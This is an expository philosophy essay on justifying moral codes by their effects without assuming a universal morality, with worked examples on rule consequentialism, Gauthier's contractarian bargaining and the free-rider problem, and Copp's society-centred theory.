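# Justifying Moral Codes by Their Outcomes Without Assuming a Universal Morality

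## What it means to justify a moral code by its effects

A moral code is a set of rules about conduct that a group teaches, mostly accepts, and enforces through blame, guilt or punishment. Many otherwise different societies have rules against lying, stealing and killing, but rules about marriage, food or debt vary much more. Defenders of a code have often traced its authority to a god, to reason, or to moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. They can instead justify the code by its effects, arguing that having it leads to better outcomes than having another code or none. For example, they might argue that when people live by the code, quarrels stay small, strangers can trade, and fewer people go hungry.

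This defence appeals especially to people who doubt that one morality is true for everyone, because effects are matters of fact. Two people who disagree about everything in ethics can still agree on how many fights broke out last year. But ranking one set of outcomes above another requires a standard, such as total well-being or the position of the worst off, and someone who doubts moral truth may have trouble explaining what gives that standard its authority.

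### Explaining a code and justifying it

Someone who asks why a society has a certain rule may want to know what caused it or what justifies it, and the two answers can be completely different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* makes a corresponding distinction between two senses of "morality". In the empirical sense, morality includes people's judgments, blame and guilt, which scientists try to explain by finding their causes. In the normative sense, morality is however people ought to live, which might turn out to be a code that no society has yet adopted. Findings about the causes may bear on how people ought to live, but only through further philosophical argument.

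Explaining why a practice persists is different from justifying it, as child marriage shows. Child marriage takes girls out of school and exposes them to violence, ill health and early death. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, asks why such practices persist even where the law prohibits them. A full answer would account for every family's motives and every neighbour's expectations, but it would not make child marriage any more defensible.

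A rule can do a great deal of good that had nothing to do with its origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, even a norm that serves some social goal usually did not emerge for that reason, and many norms that persist are inefficient and widely unpopular. We can therefore infer little about whether a rule does good from its survival, or about its origin from the good it does. To justify a code by its effects, we need to consider only the effects it has now and would continue to have.

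Some explanations of a moral code seem to undermine it. Philosophers have used evolution both to argue that ethics is an illusion and to justify particular ethical norms. Sober (1998), in *Evolution and ethics*, points out that nobody can consistently do both. Someone might think that moral feelings are merely a device for getting primates to cooperate, and then recommend moral rules because cooperation is good. They would still have to explain what makes cooperation good, because the evolutionary account does not.

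### What "no universal morality" can mean

A universal morality would be a single set of moral truths that holds for everyone, whatever they or their society accept. People who deny that it exists may mean quite different things.

The most modest claim is that there is no moral code everyone accepts, which anthropologists can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) uses "descriptive moral relativism" for a stronger claim, that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than the agreements. This stronger claim is open to dispute, since versions of the golden rule (treat others as you would have them treat you) appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in Buddhist texts as well as in Western traditions. Disagreement alone also does not show that nobody is right.

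Someone may mean instead that no single code is right for every society. This can be true even when societies share the same values. Wong (1998) notes in *Descriptive relativism* that societies may differ because they have to carry out the same values under different conditions. A dry valley needs strict rules about water and a wet one does not, though people in both may want their rules to ensure that everybody eats. Relativists reply that this cannot account for every case. Disputes over eating animals, or over sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred others, do not seem to come from applying the same value under different conditions.

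The most radical claim is that there is no moral truth independent of what people accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this kind of dependence with a diamond worth $1,000. The diamond would still be made of carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but its price depends on what people think it is worth. On this view, moral facts, if there are any, depend on what people think in the same way.

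The claim that one moral code is right for everyone is easy to confuse with the claim that moral truth is independent of opinion, but the two are largely independent. For example, a believer in caste may hold that different castes have different duties and that this is a fact about the universe. That person rejects the first claim but accepts the second.

Whether a doubt about universal morality threatens a justification by effects depends on what is being doubted. If the doubt is only about whether people everywhere accept the same code, the justification can stand, because a code can have good effects whether or not other societies share it. If the doubt is about whether one code fits all societies, a single standard for judging effects can still recommend different codes in different places. Only the denial of independent moral truth challenges the standard itself. In a 1947 statement,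 issued while the United Nations was debating human rights, the American Anthropological Association treated moral values as relative to each culture and denied that anyone could show one culture's values to be superior to another's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anyone who accepts the whole of that statement can still describe the effects of two cultures' codes, but can rank them only by the values of one of those cultures. Critics of relativism raise this objection, but most relativists deny that such rankings need a non-relative foundation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*.

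### The main positions

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) sorts much of the field by whether moral claims purport to report facts and whether some of them are true.

Moral realists, in the strong sense that matters here, think that moral claims are meant to state facts and that some moral claims are true whether or not anyone accepts them. Error theorists agree that a claim like "stealing is wrong" is meant to state a fact, but they think there are no moral facts, so no moral claim is true. Atheists similarly think that "God loves you" is meant to state a fact but isn't true.

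Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes or plans and do not describe moral facts. In an early version of this view, A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that to say stealing money is wrong is roughly to say "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Moral relativists hold that moral claims can be true, but only relative to a society or a set of norms, so "polygamy is wrong" might be true relative to one society and false relative to another.

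Act consequentialism and rule consequentialism are theories about a different question, namely which acts are wrong. According to act consequentialism, an act is wrong if some available alternative would have produced more good. According to rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose general acceptance has the best expected effects, with each possible effect weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes several versions of rule consequentialism, which differ, for example, on how many people are to accept the code.

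Justifying a moral code by its effects commits a person to less than either theory does, because it is a judgment about the code. A person can accept that judgment and still hold some other view about what makes a single act wrong.

### The bare argument, and a canal

Stripped of detail, the argument has four lines.

1. Having Code A has certain effects.
2. Those effects are better than the effects of the alternatives, including having no code.
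3. So Code A is justified.
4. So people ought to keep Code A.

The argument has three weak points: the factual claims about effects in line 1, the standard for "better" in line 2, and the step from "a better code" in line 3 to "you ought to keep it" in line 4.

An invented example helps distinguish them. A hundred households farm along one canal, 10 upstream and 90 downstream. With no code, the upstream households take as much water as they like, nobody clears the silt, and the fields at the far end go dry. Under Code A, everyone helps clear the canal, and the upstream households still take water first. Code B gives every household an equal harvest. Code C gives the upstream households a much smaller advantage than A does. Benefits are measured in sacks of grain per household per year.

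| | Each of 10 upstream households | Each of 90 downstream households | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No code | 30 | 5 | 750 |
| Code A | 40 | 11 | 1,390 |
| Code B | 14 | 14 | 1,400 |
| Code C | 25 | 13 | 1,420 |

Which code has the best effects depends on the standard used to compare them. Code C produces the highest total, 1,420 sacks. Code B is best for the worst off, since nobody has fewer than 14 sacks, compared with 13 under C and 11 under A. Only Code A makes everyone better off than they would be with no code. Each upstream household could have 30 sacks with no code, and would have 16 fewer under B and 5 fewer under C.

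The villagers could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which code to adopt, because they judge the outcomes by different standards. More data on rainfall or yields would not resolve that disagreement.

#### The standard of better

Looking only at effects does not settle which effects count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates this with a deliberately absurd theory, that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is based only on consequences but lacks any plausible account of why those consequences matter. A defender of a moral code has to provide one for grain, peace, happiness or whatever else the code is supposed to deliver.

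Even "more grain is better" depends on a choice to count sacks rather than well-being. A household's fortieth sack probably does less for it than another household's twelfth, because extra goods usually benefit people less the more they already have. If we count well-being instead, the equal shares of Code B may produce a higher total than Code C as well.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a gain in well-being itself matters more the worse off the person who receives it, a view called prioritarianism. Suppose, for simplicity, that sacks measure well-being exactly, and that each downstream sack counts *w* times as much as an upstream one. Code B then scores 140 + 1,260*w* and Code C scores 250 + 1,170*w*, so B scores higher when *w* is above 11/9, or about 1.22. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a weight of five in its own illustration, but acknowledges that prioritarians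 have difficulty choosing any particular weight without being arbitrary. This difficulty matters less in the canal case, because any weight above about 1.22 gives the same winner, but with other figures the choice of weight could determine which code wins.

Unlike the other two tests, which rank all the codes, the test that everyone must gain only rules some out. Which codes it rules out depends on the fallback, meaning what each household would get if they agreed on no code. The upstream households' fallback is 30 sacks because they happen to live near the water. If it were 20, Code C would pass the test too. Whether that kind of luck should affect which code is justified is already a moral question, or at least looks very like one.

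#### The facts about effects

The numbers in the table are assumed. Real villagers would have to estimate them, and at least two of the three codes would contain rules that nobody in the valley had ever followed. The villagers would also have to allow for households that cheat and for the difficulty of teaching the rules to children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that such calculations will often be "quite impressionistic and imprecise", but holds that people can still make some informed judgements about the likely results of different rules.

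How much imprecision matters depends on the comparison. Code C yields 20 more sacks than Code B, out of about 1,400, so a 2 per cent error could reverse their order. But even the least productive of the three codes yields 640 more sacks than having no code, and no ordinary mistake about yields would reverse that. It is much easier to know that a group is better off with some code than to know which code is best. Many confident defences of existing morality show only that it is better than having no code, then assume that it is the best one.

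#### From a better code to "you ought to keep it"

Suppose the villagers settle the facts and agree to judge the codes by the total, which makes C the best code. An upstream farmer may accept all this and still ask why a household that would have 30 sacks with no code should follow C and have 25. C is better in the sense that the valley as a whole does well, but that does not yet explain why the farmer should accept the loss of five sacks. David Hume's doubt about drawing an "ought" from an "is" applies here.

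A second difficulty arises even for people who gain from the code. Suppose that one night an upstream farmer can open a gate unseen, gain 3 sacks, and cost the downstream households 2 sacks between them. Total grain goes up by one sack. If grain is the only good at stake and the farmer has no better option, opening the gate is not wrong under act consequentialism. It is wrong under rule consequentialism if the best code forbids opening gates at night. Act consequentialists object that it is odd to judge this act by the effects of everyone's accepting a rule when the farmer knows what this act will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule consequentialist can reply that nobody should claim a permission they would not grant to everyone, and that people who think themselves less prone to error than their neighbours are usually being arrogant. Neither reply follows from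 the table. Someone who breaks the rule while taking advantage of others' restraint in this way is a free rider, and showing that the code is good for the valley does not by itself show that the free rider is making a mistake.

The best code is not always the one in force. If the valley lives by A and C would be better, a household that keeps to C's shares on its own may lose grain without making the valley any more likely to adopt C. "Ought to keep" could mean keeping the rules people have or working to replace them, and the argument alone doesn't settle which.

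Realists, expressivists and error theorists also interpret line 4 differently. For a realist, it can be plainly true. An expressivist can assert it sincerely to express a plan or an attitude. An error theorist cannot accept it as a moral truth and has to replace it with something weaker, such as advice about what serves a person's own aims. That advice would be hard to give to the upstream farmers under Code C if they care only about grain, since they do better with no code. Under Code A every household does better than it would with no code, so a defender of A can at least start from what each household already wants.

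## Moral rules as a bargain for mutual advantage

Contractarians hold that nobody has reason to keep a moral code that leaves them worse off than no code would. In their view, a code has authority because people pursuing their own ends would agree to it, each expecting to do better with it than without it. Since they judge the code only by each person's own ends, they don't have to decide whose ends are good or how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

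The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes contractarianism from "contractualism", in which people look for principles they can justify to one another out of respect. John Rawls, the best-known contractualist, imagined people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Contractarian bargainers usually know who they are and how strong their position is.

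### Hobbes and Hume

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that no one is strong enough to be safe alone, because the weakest person can kill the strongest, in secret or with the help of others. Without a common power to keep order, he wrote, nobody would farm or build, because they could not count on keeping what they produced. Life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short", and almost any settlement would be better.

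In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes sets out the terms of a settlement as rules of prudence for people who want to stay alive. They should keep their agreements and claim no right that they would refuse to everyone else. Hobbes argues that they should also acknowledge one another as equals because, even if nature had made them unequal, people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

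Hobbes doubted that agreements would hold without a power that could punish anyone who broke them, so he wanted people to let a sovereign settle their disputes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reasoning can justify totalitarian rule if life without a sovereign is bad enough. Any theory that bases moral rules on mutual advantage has the same problem. If life without an agreement is miserable enough, every code that keeps people alive leaves everyone better off, so mutual advantage alone is not enough to choose among them.

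David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740), thought that people could arrive at rules of property without a sovereign or even a promise. Two people in a boat each pull an oar because the other does. Similarly, owners find it in their interest to leave each other's goods alone as long as the others do the same, and they grow more confident in the rule as they see the trouble that comes from breaking it. Hume thought people need such rules only because goods are scarce and generosity is limited, so justice would be useless if either condition changed enough.

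Hume admitted that a single just act can do harm, as when someone returns a fortune to a miser. The benefit comes from the whole scheme of justice, and he claimed that every individual gains from it on balance, because life without justice would be "infinitely worse than the worst situation" in society. That is a bold claim about the people who are worst off in society, and even if it is true, it shows only that having some rules of property is better than having none.

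The rowing example also makes respect for property look easier to sustain than it is. *Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, ranks the outcomes for each rower, with both rowing as the best and rowing alone as the worst. Once both are rowing, neither has any reason to stop, whereas a thief does best when everyone else respects property.

### Harman's tacit bargain

Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), treated morality as a tacit agreement. For Harman, a group has an agreement when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. Nobody has to say anything or remember consenting. He drew the relativist conclusion that an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement and not in relation to another, just as a dog can be large compared with chihuahuas and small compared with dogs in general.

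The thesis applies only to what Harman calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought not to have done something. Harman thinks such a judgment implies that the person has a reason to comply, and that reasons come from a person's own goals, desires or intentions. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, raised to feel nothing for outsiders, who has orders to kill a bank manager. According to Harman, saying that the employee ought not to do it would be a misuse of language, though we can still call the employee a criminal and send for the police. Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, replies that the remark is only pointless, because the employee would understand it even though it would change nothing.

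Harman's main evidence for a bargain is that most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. For example, they think a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others who need organs, even though doctors have a duty to save as many patients as they can. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, because sympathy would seem to favour the five.

Harman argues that the duty to help others is weaker than the duty not to harm them because the people who reached the agreement had unequal power and resources. Rich and poor alike gain if everyone tries not to harm others, so they can all accept a strong duty not to harm. A strong duty to help would be a bad deal for the rich and strong, who would do most of the helping and get little in return. The two sides therefore compromise on a weaker duty to help.

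Critics doubt that bargaining would have this result. Lomasky asks why the rich would accept even a weak duty to help, since they would rarely need help themselves. He also reports a counterexample from Christopher New, in which one person is strong but poor and another is weak but rich. A ban on harm is a bad deal for the strong person, who has little to fear from the weak one and could take the weak one's wealth.

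Harman could give the same reply to both objections. If the poor are able to harm the rich, they can offer not to in exchange for the rich accepting a weak duty to help them. But this reply implies that people should get more help the more dangerous they are, and most people don't think about the duty to help that way.

Even a correct explanation of a moral rule might not justify it. Lomasky's *Reply to Harman* (1980) argues that people would be inclined to revise their duty to help if they learned that it is weak only because the rich refused to accept a stronger one. Harman had said in 1975 that he was explaining the weakness of this duty, not endorsing it. He thinks that people can criticise their agreement from within, by showing that parts of it conflict. On his view, if a slaveholding society has other principles which, given the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves, its slaveholders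 ought to free them. If a society has no such principles, Harman can still call slavery there unjust, but he thinks it inappropriate to say that its slaveholders were morally wrong to own slaves. Many readers will see that as a reason to reject the theory.

### Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains

David Gauthier had a more ambitious aim in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) than Harman did. He wanted to show which agreement rational people would reach and why they would keep it, even if they cared nothing for one another. He began by adapting a question from Hume, who had asked in the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) what use a theory of morals could be unless its duties were "the true interest of each individual". Gauthier's version, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, requires duties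 that are "truly endorsed in each individual's reason". Under this version, it can be rational to keep a duty even on an occasion when breaking it would be to one's advantage.

Gauthier divides the gains by a rule he calls minimax relative concession. Each person starts by claiming as much as they could get without making the others prefer to walk away. A person's relative concession is the amount they give up from that claim, divided by the difference between the claim and their fallback. It ranges from 0, for someone who gets everything they claimed, to 1, for someone who gets only their fallback. The rule selects the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

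Suppose Ada and Ben can catch 100 fish a week together, and every fish is worth the same to both of them. Without an agreement, Ada would have 30 and Ben would have 10. Ada can claim up to 90, since Ben would refuse to take less than 10, and Ben can claim up to 70.

If Ada gets *x* fish, she concedes 90 − *x*. Ben gets 100 − *x*, so he concedes 70 − (100 − *x*), which is *x* − 30. Each of them has 60 fish at stake between claim and fallback. Any change that reduces one concession increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

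(90 − *x*)/60 = (*x* − 30)/60, so *x* = 60.

| | Ada | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback | 30 | 10 |
| Largest claim | 90 | 70 |
| Share under the rule | 60 | 40 |
| Relative concession | 30/60 = 1/2 | 30/60 = 1/2 |

An equal split of 50 fish each would mean that Ada concedes 40/60 and Ben only 20/60, so the rule rejects it.

In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain between people who each want as much as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he instead described rational cooperators who look for an outcome in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. Among such outcomes, they choose the one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A person's proportionate gain is what they gain divided by the most they could have gained. In Ada and Ben's case, this equals 1 minus the relative concession, so Ada still gets 60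 and Ben 40.

#### Unequal fallbacks

Ada and Ben each gain 30 from working together, so Ada stays 20 ahead. If *a* is Ada's fallback and *b* is Ben's, Ada's share is 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2. If her fallback rose from 30 to 40, she would get 65 and Ben 35, although they would catch no more fish than before. She would also get 65 if she instead reduced Ben's fallback from 10 to 0. A rule like this rewards people for damaging one another's alternatives before they start to talk. Rawls described the danger as "to each according to his threat advantage".

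Gauthier therefore limits which fallbacks count. Under his version of the "Lockean proviso", named after John Locke, people may not bring to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off. Suppose Ada and Ben would each catch 20 fish alone, and Ada has 30 only because she takes 10 from Ben's nets. Gauthier would reset their fallbacks to 20 each, and they would split the catch 50–50. If Ada has 30 because she is better at fishing, she keeps that advantage in the bargain. The proviso might also lower the fallback of the upstream households on the canal, because they get their 30 sacks without a code by taking water that would otherwise reach their neighbours.

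The limit looks like a moral principle, but contractarians are supposed to derive moral principles from the agreement. Gauthier defends it on strategic grounds, arguing that people will not reliably keep an agreement reached under coercion. His argument has some force. If the deal requires Ada to give up raiding Ben's nets for good, Ben can later refuse to keep paying her for a threat she can no longer carry out.

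But suppose Ada can go back to raiding whenever she likes. Ben gets 40 fish under the tainted deal and 10 without it, so his own ends give him good reason to keep it. The strategic argument works best once the threat of coercion is gone, and fails while the victim is still weak. A contractarian who wants the limit to protect Ben in that case seems to need the moral premise that Ada should not profit from taking his fish.

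Philosophers similarly disagree about whether contractarians may assume that bargainers are symmetrically placed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Thrasher (2014) argues that such assumptions are substantive constraints that contractarians are not entitled to, while Johanna Thoma (2015) defends their use.

Harman avoids the problem by making the rule against coerced agreements part of the agreement itself. In a society without such a rule, the weakest members would then have no principle to appeal to.

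### The free rider

Fair terms do not remove the free rider's temptation to break the agreement in secret. Harman replies that agreeing consists in intending to do one's part, so anyone who has really agreed already has a motive to do it. He concedes that someone who only pretends to agree may have no reason to stop pretending.

Hobbes gives the objection to a character called the Foole, who says it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits you. Hobbes replies that we should judge an action by what the person could foresee, not by a lucky result. He argues that nobody can survive without allies, and that someone who declares it reasonable to deceive allies can stay in a group only if its members make a mistake, so it is foolish to stake your life on that.

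This is a good argument against cheating openly or often, especially when expulsion means death. But the Foole can keep his willingness to cheat secret. In a large and settled society, a person may have good evidence that a particular breach will go undiscovered, and may have little to lose if it is discovered.

Hume's "sensible knave" is such a person, who accepts honesty as a general rule and "takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume admits that anyone drawn to this reasoning will be hard to answer. He says that honest people value their peace of mind and integrity more than money, that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation tend to give in to some larger temptation and ruin themselves, and that even successful knaves have given up their character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), calls it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer.

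Hume's claim about temptation describes how people behave, and it might be true of most knaves. His appeal to integrity works only for people who already care about it. If each person's own ends are the only standard, Hume can't point to any mistake that a contented and careful knave has made.

#### When it pays to be a conditional cooperator

Gauthier hoped to do better by asking what kind of person it is in our interest to be. A conditional cooperator keeps agreements with people they expect to do the same, and refuses to deal with anyone else. An exploiter breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits them. Gauthier's argument requires that people can tell the two apart fairly often, a condition Robert Koons (1994) describes as people being at least "translucent".

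Suppose that two people meet once. We can set the scale of payoffs so that a successful exploiter gets 1 and the victim gets 0. The other quantities are:

- *c*, what each person gets if both cooperate
- *n*, what each gets if neither does, where 1 > *c* > *n* > 0
- *r*, the proportion of conditional cooperators in the population
- *p*, the chance that two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate
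- *q*, the chance that an exploiter who meets a conditional cooperator succeeds in fooling them

A conditional cooperator expects *n* as a baseline. With chance *rp* they meet and recognise a fellow cooperator, which adds *c* − *n*. With chance (1 − *r*)*q* they meet an exploiter who fools them, which costs them *n*. Their expected payoff is:

*n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*

An exploiter also expects *n* as a baseline and gains 1 − *n* whenever they meet and fool a cooperator:

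*n* + *rq*(1 − *n*)

It pays to be a conditional cooperator when the first amount is larger. Subtracting *n* from both, moving the loss to the other side and dividing by *rq*(*c* − *n*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/[*r*(*c* − *n*)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of meeting exploiters, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

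Suppose *n* is 1/3, *c* is 2/3 and *r* is 1/2. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so *p*/*q* must be greater than 3. A conditional cooperator must therefore be more than three times as likely to recognise another conditional cooperator as to be fooled by an exploiter. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, conditional cooperators expect a payoff of about 0.42 and exploiters about 0.37. If exploiters get better at deception and *q* rises to 0.25, conditional cooperators expect about 0.39 and exploiters about 0.42.

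With the same payoffs, *p* has to be more than 11 times *q* if only one person in ten is a conditional cooperator, and still more than about twice *q* if nearly everyone is. Gauthier's argument therefore gives people little reason to be among the first honest members of a corrupt society.

#### Secret breaches

The condition compares only two types of person. A third type might behave exactly like a conditional cooperator except when certain that nobody will ever find out. Others will usually be right to trust this person, who gets nearly all the benefits of cooperating plus the gains from an occasional secret breach. Gauthier can exclude this type only if people can detect even that narrow exception in someone's character, or if it is psychologically difficult to be honest with only that exception. Either might be true, but that depends on facts about human psychology that are not in the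 formula. When people deal with each other repeatedly, a cheater can lose future cooperation, but only if the cheating is discovered.

Another difficulty is that it may be rational to become a conditional cooperator but not to act like one when the time comes. Gauthier argues that if the disposition is rational, so is acting on it. But once the others have done their part, a person who wants only the best result for themselves would do better to cheat. Jean Hampton raised a similar problem for Hobbes. If self-interest leads people to break agreements in the state of nature, it should also lead them to break the social contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Moehler (2020) argues that Gauthier escapes the problem only by building morality into his account of practical reasoning, which would mean he assumes part of what he set out to prove.

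### Foot on people who do not share the ends

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Philippa Foot accepted that some people may have no reason to be moral. Immanuel Kant had held that moral demands are categorical. Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* explains that a categorical imperative applies to people whatever their desires or interests, while a hypothetical one applies only to people with certain desires or interests. For example, "Leave by six" is hypothetical if it applies only to people who want to catch the early train.

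Foot thought that moral rules work like rules of etiquette. A rule of etiquette applies to people who don't care about etiquette, in the sense that they break it if they ignore it, but that alone does not give them a reason to obey it. According to Bruce Hauptli's notes on the paper (2013), she traced the apparently superior force of moral demands to the way people teach them. Nakul Krishna, in *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020), quotes her as finding "an element of deception in the official line about morality".

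On Foot's view, Hume's knave is unjust but may not be irrational. Foot can say that the employee of Murder, Incorporated acts wrongly, which Harman will not say, but she has to admit that the wrongness may give the killer no reason to stop. Her proposal also allows more kinds of motive than Gauthier's. People can have reason to be moral because they care about justice or other people's suffering, even if they don't expect to profit.

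How well such a morality would work depends on how many people have those ends. In *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1971), a reply to Foot's earlier paper, Lewis White Beck grants that it could work in practice if people shared the relevant desires or interests. If they do not, those who care about justice can still restrain the others, but cannot show that the others have made a mistake.

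Foot later gave up this position. In *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?* she wrote that she had been taking for granted "that reasons had to be based on an agent's desires". Her critics had objected that she made the standards of right and wrong objective but let whether to follow them depend on each person's desires, and she now agreed. Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot on Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (2021) describes her mature view as basing morality on natural facts about human life and the kind of creatures we are.

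If Foot's later view is right, the knave can have a reason to be just without wanting anything that justice would bring. But accepting this view means giving up the main attraction of the bargaining theories, which is that they need no standard beyond the ends people already have. Foot's change of mind does not itself show that reasons can exist without desires, and Harman and Gauthier would want an argument for that.

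### People with nothing to bargain with

A bargain for mutual advantage gives each person a reason to include only those who can offer a benefit or make a credible threat. Infants, some severely disabled people and most animals can do neither. If moral duties come only from such bargains, we seem to have no duties to them. Critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find this unacceptable.

Hume, in *Of Justice*, accepted part of this conclusion. He imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain us and the creatures could own nothing. He said this is plainly our situation with animals. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, notes that on this account true society exists only among people who are roughly equal.

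Gentle treatment may be worth a lot to these creatures, but it depends entirely on the kindness of the strong, who often misjudge who is powerless. Hume remarked that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to see Native Americans as such creatures, and to throw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

Bargainers can also exclude people who are able to contribute. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills argue that men have in effect had a contract to dominate women, and white people a contract to dominate everyone else. Contractarians reply that such arrangements are irrational because they waste the gains from cooperating with those they exclude. That is true only if the dominant group would gain more from cooperation than from domination. A slaveholder who profits from unpaid labour might lose by paying wages. Gauthier's limit on fallbacks would disallow the slaveholder's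 starting point, but this again raises the question of whether the limit is already a moral premise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Becker (2005) replies from within the theory that excluding disabled people wastes potential gains, because many already contribute and many others could with suitable accommodation or rehabilitation. For those who could not contribute even with this help, he proposes a mutually advantageous insurance scheme that guarantees everyone a decent standard of care. But healthy people who know they are healthy have no self-interested reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. They might agree to equal premiums if nobody knew their own condition, but contractarian bargainers normally know theirs.

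Also in 2005, Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued that people gain most from an agreement when they trust one another, because trust makes the agreement easier to enforce. Someone who depends on others for care can contribute by trusting them and helping to create a climate of trust. This account includes many people whom a narrower idea of contribution would exclude, but it does not obviously cover a newborn, or someone too cognitively impaired to decide to trust anyone. It also makes a person's moral protection depend on how useful their trust is to others.

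Infants seem easier to include, since most will grow up to contribute and most have parents who insist on their protection. But neither reason applies to an infant with a fatal illness and no family.

Harman relies on coherence to extend moral rules to animals. A group that condemns cruelty to people but allows cruelty to animals seems arbitrary, so its members have some reason to extend the rule, even though animals never agreed to anything. How far they have reason to extend it depends on what else the group accepts. Andrew Cohen (2007, 2009) suggests that a bargainer can demand protection for an animal as a condition of the deal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that his dog Rosko has moral standing of its own. If Jane agrees and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob.

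Cohen's reply requires bargainers to care about someone besides themselves, an assumption that many contractarians reject. Julia Tanner (2013) objects that the animals' standing would still depend on the bargainers' preferences. They might protect dogs but not pigs, or drop the protection whenever it became expensive.

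## Judging a moral code by how well it serves a society

The bargaining theories judge a moral code by what each person gets out of it. Another approach is to ask what moral codes are for. Knives are for cutting, so a knife that cuts well is a good knife, and we can see this without a theory of value. If moral codes also have a purpose, such as enabling people to live together, then a code that serves that purpose better is a better code. This standard would come from a fact about what moral codes are for, so people who doubt moral truth could use it too.

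This approach may also better justify protecting people who have nothing to bargain with. A society may need rules that protect infants, for example, even if infants can offer nothing in return. But a code that does its job well does not make the job worth doing, just as a knife that is good for stabbing people does not justify stabbing them. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, objects to arguing from the function of morality, but David Copp, David Wong and Philip Kitcher have each based a theory on that kind of argument.

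### Copp on what a society needs

Copp set out his "society-centred" theory in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995). He starts from the difficulties of living in a group, where people have to get along, deal with common problems and cooperate well enough to meet their needs. They need a shared moral code to do this, and some codes would serve them better than others.

Copp's account of moral truth in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* relies on a distinction between claims and rules. The claim "Torture is wrong" can be true or false, but the rule "Do not torture anyone!" cannot, because it is an order. On his view, the claim is true when the matching rule has the right kind of standing, and a moral rule has standing if it belongs to the code that would best enable the society to meet its needs. Etiquette may work the same way. Wearing a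 hat indoors is impolite if the rule against it has standing, and a local custom may have standing because following such customs makes company more pleasant.

Copp originally described the best code for a society as the one the society would be rational to choose, though he did not mean that anyone had chosen it or would vote for it. He later dropped the reference to rational choice, partly because a standard of rational choice would itself need justifying, which risked a regress. In his revised version, the best code is the one that would enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values better than any alternative would.

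Copp compares wrongness with weight. An object weighs different amounts on Earth and Mars because weight depends on gravity, but its weight in each place is a matter of fact. Similarly, an act can be wrong relative to the code that is best for one society but not relative to the code that is best for another. This makes Copp a relativist, but he is also a moral realist, because the members of a society can't make a code the best one for them by accepting it. Harman made wrongness relative to the agreement that people actually have, whereas on Copp's theory everyone in a society can agree about morality and be mistaken.

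That would happen much less often if a society's existing moral values counted in favour of a code. If a society values the obedience of wives, for example, a code that requires wives to obey would further that value, so the society's present morality would count as evidence for itself. Copp therefore considers only a society's needs and any non-moral values it has. In his example, a code that permits birth control might serve a society best even though its members firmly accept a code that prohibits it. They would then be wrong to condemn birth control, and might be unlikely to change their minds soon.

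Copp thinks all societies have the same needs, so societies in similar circumstances would generally do best with similar codes. Whether any rule belongs to the best code for every society is an empirical question, but he thinks the philosopher David Braybrooke has made a plausible case that some do. *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* (Copp, 1997) also argues that some acts can be wrong without qualification, and that animals and members of other societies can have moral status in their own right. The best code for a society might therefore protect dogs for their own sake. But it would be the best code only because it served the society, and a code that ignored stray dogs might serve the society just as well.

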